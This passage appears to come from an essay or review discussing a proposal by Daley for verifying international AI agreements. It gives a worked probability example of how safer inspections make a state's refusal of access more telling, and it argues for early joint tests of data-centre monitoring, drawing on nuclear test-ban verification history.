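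Filterability would also make refusals more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, that cheats refuse access 80 per cent of the time, and that honest states refuse 20 per cent of the time to protect their secrets. After a refusal, the chance that the state is cheating is about 31 per cent. If safer inspections cut honest refusals to 2 per cent, the chance after a refusal would be about 82 per cent. Protecting honest states' secrets would therefore also help the accuser.

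Daley also wants rivals to test monitoring together before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree on which forms of cheating to test, have others repeat the experiments, and publish the range of uncertainty where secrecy allowed. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 came after more than a decade of accusations, when both governments had positions to defend. An international group of seismologists began earlier in the process, developing and testing methods that were later adopted in the 1996 ban, but its work took two decades. AI is changing too fast to wait that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests, which could start as separate national or unofficial exercises. The tests could also measure how often compliant data centres produce suspicious readings, which drafters would need to know before setting deadlines and penalties.
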